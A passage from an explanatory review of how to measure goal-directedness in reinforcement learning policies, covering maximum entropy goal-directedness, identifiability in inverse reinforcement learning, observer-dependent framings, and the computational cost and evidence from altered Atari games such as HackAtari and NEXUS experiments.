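The formula correctly classifies the wanderer as not goal-directed, but it does not distinguish a policy that pursues the intended goal from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The method can also produce probabilities for individual goals. These would distinguish the two policies once the goal has moved, but not in the top row, because "go to the usual square" and "go wherever the goal is" predict the same steps there.

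A high score on the training distribution is good evidence that some goal predicts the policy there, but it does not help identify which of the goals that coincide in training will predict the policy elsewhere.

### What further environments can settle

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides reward ambiguity into two types. Representational ambiguity comes from changes to the reward function, such as rescaling, that never affect which behaviour is optimal. Experimental ambiguity comes from not having seen the agent in situations where its possible goals would lead to different behaviour, as with the coin and the end of the level. Knowing the agent's optimal policy in an environment gives a set of linear constraints on the rewards, and each new environment can rule out more of the remaining reward functions.

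Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we can determine an agent's rewards up to a constant if we know its soft-optimal policy in two environments with different discount rates or sufficiently different transition rules.

These results assume that the agent finds a new optimal or soft-optimal policy in each environment, which a frozen policy can't do. The mouse that always chooses right will keep doing so on the very slippery ice, where it usually ends up on the left. An IRL algorithm that assumed optimal planning would infer that the mouse now wants to be on the left. According to Arghal and colleagues, behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal if the observer sees everything relevant and can design environments, and if the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold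 for agents based on language models. In CoinRun, researchers can design environments by placing coins and walls wherever they like, but the agents clearly don't generalise perfectly.

A reward function inferred in one environment may also be useless in another. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the ordinary ice takes the mouse to its chosen side 75% of the time. One reward function gives 1 point for ending up on the right. Another gives 0.75 points for choosing right and 0.25 for choosing left, wherever the mouse ends up. On this ice, both functions give choosing right an expected reward of 0.75 and choosing left 0.25, so even a soft-optimal mouse would behave the same way under both. On the very slippery ice, a mouse that can adapt should choose left if it is rewarded for ending up on the right, but should still choose right if it is rewarded for the choice itself.

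Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that fits perfectly in one can have any expected values in the other. The proof requires rewards that may depend on the state the agent ends up in, as they do here. The result doesn't count against reward functions that experimenters have tested in both environments. Skalse and colleagues also note that ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward function leads to the same result in the intended application.

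### Scores that depend on the observer

So far the difficulty has been finding out which goal a policy has. Two papers make a stronger objection, that there may be no fact about goal-directedness apart from an observer's choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that anyone who calls a system an agent has already decided where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Without a restriction on which goals are meaningful, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

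MEG depends on where the observer draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. In one of the paper's examples, a learning algorithm uses a neural network, and the agent could include the computer's random number generator and the whole network, or only the last few layers. The boundary also matters for the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, if its mistakes come from a random number generator. The mouse's movements are the same wherever the boundary is drawn, but its MEG is not. If the generator is part of the mouse, MEG is 0.19. If the generator is part of the environment, the mouse always makes the correct choice and the environment sometimes sends it the wrong way, like the ice, so MEG is 0.69, the maximum. The same applies to an epsilon-greedy policy, whose random moves an observer can count as the agent's mistakes or as slips caused by the environment.

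The example supports the claim that scores depend on a frame. The paper's further claim, that the choice of frame is arbitrary, is less convincing. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people routinely measure it, although physics has rules for converting speeds between frames and no such rules exist for goal-directedness. The argument is also purely philosophical for now and doesn't define a frame mathematically. The paper itself suggests that an observer could choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, and if that works, some frames are better than others.

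Rajcic and Søgaard focus more on the goals themselves. Any goal with several conditions has a slightly more specific neighbour with one more condition. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just an end to its hunger. An observer can design an experiment to test each distinction, but there will always be more distinctions to test. Interpretations of the CoinRun agent's goal followed this pattern, changing from the coin to the end of the level and then to the wall. In their view, several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so anyone who adopts Dennett's intentional stance must give up objective measurement.

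*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. It concedes most of what Rajcic and Søgaard say but denies that this makes the measure useless. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to agreeing, since they write that the measures are not fundamentally misguided and ask researchers to state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only in appropriate settings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the result a property of the policy or of the policy together with a model of it.

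MEG is relative to the choice of variables, boundary, distribution of situations and rival forecast, but two observers who agree on these will calculate the same score. They can also test candidate goals against behaviour in new situations. "Go to the wall" and "move right" described the CoinRun agent equally well until the wall became permeable. The agent then went through it 114 times out of 114, which showed that "move right" was the better description.

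Some goals can never be told apart this way, because they lead to the same behaviour in every environment. This doesn't matter for predicting a frozen policy, but it would matter to someone who planned to train the policy further. For example, a mouse that hates cheese but always chooses the worst action for its goal will go to the cheese. If further training fixed its planning without changing its goal, it would run away from the cheese.

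## Computational cost and the evidence from Atari

Each of these measures compares a policy with other policies, or with versions of itself trained in other environments, and producing those comparison policies takes most of the computing time. A planner can produce them in moments for a small grid, but training one agent on one Atari 2600 game takes hours. *HackAtari* (2024) describes the emulated Atari games as by far the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning.

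### A training run for every forecast

Computing maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) involves adjusting β in steps, each of which needs a new soft-optimal policy. MacDermott and colleagues ran their CliffWorld experiments on a personal laptop. With 40 squares, four actions and, say, 40 moves per episode, soft value iteration computes 40 × 4 × 40 = 6,400 values for each β. A thousand steps would take 6.4 million values, which is a very small computation for a laptop.

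An Atari agent usually sees the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so its input is 28,224 numbers. The console's memory is a more compact description of the game, but its 128 bytes still have about 10^308 possible states, too many for a table to hold a value for each. MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing MEG may be intractable in settings like this.

A neural network can replace the table. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), fitting one network to the soft values of actions gives soft Q-learning, and adding a second network for the values of states gives soft actor-critic. But a network trained for one β is not soft-optimal for another, so each step of the search may need its own training run.

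*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for about 120 Atari agents trained with PPO, a common training method. Most runs took 4 to 6 hours, and all the runs together took 500 to 700 GPU hours. At five hours per run on one GPU, a search over 20 values of β would take 100 hours, and a search over 1,000 values would take about seven months. Soft methods may be faster or slower than PPO, and starting each run from the previous run's network would save some time.

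If the utility function is known, a researcher can avoid most of this computation. Known-utility MEG depends on a policy only through its return, so the same soft-optimal policies can be reused for every frozen policy in that game. Ten training runs with different values of β would take about 50 hours and give ten points on a curve of MEG against return. The researcher could then use the curve to find any policy's MEG from its average return. This works only if all episodes have the same number of steps, so lost games would have to be padded with steps in which nothing happens.

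Poor training would introduce errors into the curve. A badly trained substitute is less random than the most random policy with the same return, so the estimate of MEG would be too high. A researcher could instead score the substitute's predictions of the frozen policy's actions directly, but that estimate could be too high or too low. A network trained similarly to the frozen policy may share its tendencies and so predict it better than a truly soft-optimal policy would.

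The substitute may also fail to reach the return. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents typically scored 1,836 points, while agents trained with another method, C51, scored about 124,000. A soft learner that got stuck near the PPO score would provide no forecast for the C51 agents. This is a real risk because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes, the entropy bonus makes a learner spread probability over many actions instead of seeking out uncertain states.

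An unknown utility function adds a second search, over candidate utility functions. Each candidate has its own soft-optimal policies, so a curve computed for one cannot be reused for the next.

The comparison between agents and devices requires the best actions for each candidate goal, so four goals would take four training runs, or about 20 hours. The devices would be a bigger problem than the agents. A habit formula that treated every screen as a separate context would seldom meet the same screen twice, so it would keep giving every action nearly the same probability. Almost any goal that the policy pursued even loosely would predict its actions better, and the comparison would nearly always classify the policy as an agent.

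### Many policies, or many environments

Counting reward functions requires many policies for the same environment, because the classifier learns from examples. Xu and Rivera trained 100 tables for Taxi. Training 100 Atari agents would take about 500 hours, close to the total Blüml and colleagues used. Training 5,000 agents, the number of policies a planner computed for the ten-state experiments, would take 25,000 hours, or nearly three years on one processor.

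These agents would also need random rewards that they could learn from. Giving each screen its own random reward would fail as it did in CartPole, because screens rarely repeat exactly. The researcher would have to attach rewards to objects or events, such as touching a diver, and that choice would partly determine which goals the measure could detect.

Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure instead needs many versions of the environment. The mouse-on-the-ice example has three ordinary variables and three mechanism variables, which give 30 ordered pairs to test. If each variable has two possible values, the four variables outside a pair have 2^4 = 16 settings, so the procedure makes at most 30 × 16 = 480 comparisons.

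It can stop testing a pair as soon as it finds a difference, but it has to try all 16 settings to rule an arrow out. The mouse's graph has 7 arrows, so the 23 missing arrows alone take 368 comparisons. For n variables with two values each, the maximum is n × (n − 1) × 2^(n − 2):

| Variables, including mechanisms | Ordered pairs | Settings of the other variables | Most comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
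| 6 | 30 | 16 | 480 |
| 10 | 90 | 256 | 23,040 |
| 20 | 380 | 262,144 | 100 million |
| 40 | 1,560 | 275 billion | 429 trillion |

Most of these comparisons could share experiments, and many only require setting a variable by hand in a single episode. Changing a mechanism takes more computation, because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can respond only by training again. Suppose 20 of the 40 variables are mechanisms and one of those is the agent's policy. The other 19 have 2^19 = 524,288 settings. At five hours per training run, covering them all would take about 300 years on one processor, even without repeated runs to allow for chance.

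Kenton and colleagues mention that more efficient discovery algorithms exist, but these usually rely on stronger assumptions. A researcher could also test one arrow instead of the full graph, for example whether the policy responds to the removal of enemies from a game. Three training runs with enemies and three without would take about 30 hours.

### Inferring a reward from play

No published study appears to have computed any formal goal-directedness score for an Atari policy. Recent studies that report such scores, such as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* and the gridworld experiments of Arghal and colleagues, tested language models. The nearest evidence for Atari comes from attempts to infer rewards from play and from tests of trained agents in altered games.

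In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) tried to recover a reward function from the behaviour of a trained neural policy, which is much the same problem that a search for unknown-utility MEG faces. They trained the demonstrator agents with PPO on the game's real reward, then inferred a reward from eight recorded episodes of each agent.

To avoid solving the game again for every candidate reward, Tucker and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks side by side. The reward network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from those of a policy network, and the policy network learns to earn the rewards that the reward network assigns. This takes much less computation than a full training run at each step, but training is unstable because the rewards keep changing while the policy network learns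 from them. Tucker and colleagues reduced the instability by keeping the mean and spread of the rewards fixed, and by training the reward network on moves from older versions of the policy as well as the latest one.

They tested the method on two games. In Catcher, a simple non-Atari game, the player gains a point for each falling block the paddle catches and loses one for each block it misses. The best versions of the method played about as well as the demonstrator. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the demonstrator scored over 400 points, while the basic method scored zero, the same as random play. The improved versions scored some points but far fewer than the demonstrator. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

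Either network could have caused the low Enduro scores. The reward network may not have captured the importance of avoiding collisions, or the policy network may have failed to learn from a good reward. In a search for unknown-utility MEG, either failure could make a goal-directed policy look less goal-directed than it is, as happened on a small scale in CliffWorld.

More basically, a successful fit might not reveal a goal. When the reward network's input includes the action as well as the screen, its ideal output is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes that action, which is the trivial reward function that fits any policy. In Catcher, a version with only the screen as input did about as well, which is encouraging. The Enduro tests always included the action, so they would have to be repeated without it to provide any evidence about goals.

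The reward network also tended to memorise the eight episodes, so it failed to recognise new play by the same demonstrator. Tucker and colleagues used so few because they wanted a method that could work with human demonstrations, which are slow to collect. A researcher with a frozen policy can record thousands of episodes, so memorisation should be less of a problem.

These experiments show what went wrong in 2018 and don't establish the limit of what is possible now. Another approach had already done better on Atari. Tucker and colleagues describe 2017 work by Paul Christiano and others in which people compared pairs of clips and a network learned a reward function from their choices. Agents trained on that reward function matched ordinary reinforcement learning in most of the games. But this method recovers what the people want, and it can't be used to recover a frozen policy's goals because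 the policy can't supply comparisons between clips.

### Trained agents in easier games

The HackAtari software changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. It can remove enemies, stop objects from moving or change colours. The first release had 50 variations on 16 games, and the version that Blüml and colleagues describe has more than 224 on 33 games.

Blüml and colleagues focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. An agent may score lower in a harder game just because the game is harder, but if its score collapses in an easier one, it was probably relying on something other than the skills the game seems to require.

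They took agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games and tested them, without further training, on 32 variations of 17 games. The table gives typical scores before and after some of these changes. DQN and PPO are standard training methods. The IMPALA agents differ in both training method and network.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
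| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| StarGunner: flying enemies keep still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

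The scores didn't always fall. Two of the three kinds of agent did much better in StarGunner when the flying enemies stopped moving. IMPALA also held up better than the others overall, although its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues used to compare agents with people.

About 130 people took part in that comparison. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze. So players could still win plenty of points in games like Kangaroo and Seaquest without the enemies.

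The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' policies were frozen. The results also don't show whether the training processes would have adapted. Testing that would require training new agents on the altered games, which would take about as long as training on the originals because the changes barely slow the emulator.

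Blüml and colleagues call the policies misaligned, but a low score can also come from a lack of skill. In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier work had found that trained agents use the paddle to judge where the ball is. When the opponent stands still, this cue fails, and the agent may misjudge the ball's position while still trying to return it, in whatever sense it was trying before. Common tools for showing which parts of the screen influence a network wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

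Kangaroo is harder to interpret. The player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey and can earn points on the way by collecting fruit and punching monkeys. An agent whose goal was to punch monkeys would have nothing to do once they were gone, so it could easily score zero. An agent whose goal was to reach the joey could also score zero if it handled the unfamiliar screens badly. Known-utility MEG for the game score wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

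Some agents in the study received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes made little difference to them, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. The SCoBots agents, which choose actions with decision trees, were the most robust, and their performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Object lists evidently help, but they don't stop a policy from relying on regularities that hold only in the original game.

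### Points and the goal in the manual

The score in an Atari game is only a rough guide to what the player is supposed to do. The Seaquest manual gives the goal as rescuing divers, but shooting sharks and submarines also earns points. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) therefore measured trained agents by their score and also by how many divers they picked up in Seaquest and how far they climbed towards the joey in Kangaroo.

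The researchers compared two standard methods, PPO and PQN, with their own system, NEXUS, which consists of several skills, such as fighting enemies or fetching divers, and a controller that chooses among them at every step. A language model drafted the skills and most of their rewards from the game's manual, and the researchers corrected the drafts. All the agents received lists of objects instead of pixels. The figures are averages over six training runs.

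| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Kangaroo score | Progress through the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, learned controller | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, controller with fixed rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules plus learning | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |

In Seaquest, PQN scored more points than PPO but picked up fewer divers. Known-utility MEG would follow these averages and rate PQN as more goal-directed towards points and PPO as more goal-directed towards divers. The number of divers varied a lot between PQN's training runs, so this reversal may be due to chance. The gap is larger in Kangaroo, where NEXUS with rules plus learning scored slightly less than PQN but got nearly twice as far through the level.

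NEXUS does better on the manual's goals partly because its designers gave it separate rewards for things like fetching divers. Its results therefore don't show that a network trained only on the score would learn those goals. PPO and PQN are closer to score-only training, and Emunds and colleagues found that both mostly learned to shoot enemies in Seaquest.

The researchers also removed the enemies from Seaquest. PPO and PQN then scored zero, which matches the earlier results, but they picked up four or five divers per game. Divers bring points only when the submarine surfaces with a full load of six, so the score didn't reflect some behaviour that served the manual's goal. Counting the divers picked up isn't a perfect measure either, since the goal is to bring them to the surface.

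NEXUS with fixed rules did much better without enemies. Its score rose from 2,229 to 9,417, and the number of divers it fetched rose from 12.4 to 41. One of its rules is to fight when an enemy is close, so with no enemies around it spent more time fetching divers. A frozen policy can cope well with an altered game if its existing rules happen to suit it, but Kenton and colleagues' definition wouldn't count that as adaptation because the policy hasn't changed. The rules suited the altered version of Kangaroo less well. Removing the threats there cut the same controller's progress from 84% to 52%.

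### Making the calculation smaller

One way to reduce the computation is to train the soft-optimal policies in a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, instead of in the real game. Dreamer, a well-known method of this kind, needs less real experience than ordinary training. But a model is reliable only in situations like those it was trained on. A soft-optimal policy with a low β plays almost at random and gets into positions that a skilled agent never reaches, so recordings of the frozen policy wouldn't be enough to train the model. If the model wrongly predicted a reward, the soft-optimal policy would learn to pursue it, and its forecasts would be wrong too. A world model would also save only a modest amount of computation on Atari, where the emulator is already fast.

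Describing the game by its objects would save much more. Tucker and colleagues point out that a Pong screen can be described by the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, plus the score. If we divide each paddle's vertical position and both coordinates of the ball into 20 steps, and allow nine directions for the ball, a single rally, where the score doesn't matter, has 20^4 × 9 = 1.44 million states. An ordinary computer could run exact soft value iteration on a table of that size for each β.

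The main error would come from rounding. On an 84-pixel screen, each step is about four pixels, so the table would treat some hits and near misses as the same state, even though the difference between them decides a rally. Finer steps would reduce this error, but halving the step size for all four positions would make the table 16 times as large.

Extracting the objects can go wrong too. Tucker and colleagues found that ordinary networks for compressing images often lost small objects, and in one reconstructed Pong screen the ball had almost disappeared. Emunds and colleagues simulated imperfect detection by making 10% of detections fail and adding random errors of about three pixels. When they did this only after training, every agent did worse in Seaquest but, to their surprise, better in Kangaroo. A researcher therefore couldn't assume that errors like these make a policy look less competent.

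Testing a short list of candidate goals is probably the most practical shortcut. For Kangaroo, the list could be points, height climbed and monkeys punched. Ten values of β for each goal would take 30 training runs, or about 150 hours, which is well below what Blüml and colleagues used for training. The result would show which of the three goals best predicts what a frozen PPO agent does in the original game. It would miss any goal that isn't on the list, such as catching falling apples, so the highest of the three scores could understate how goal-directed the agent is overall. Poorly trained soft-optimal policies would push the scores up instead, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.
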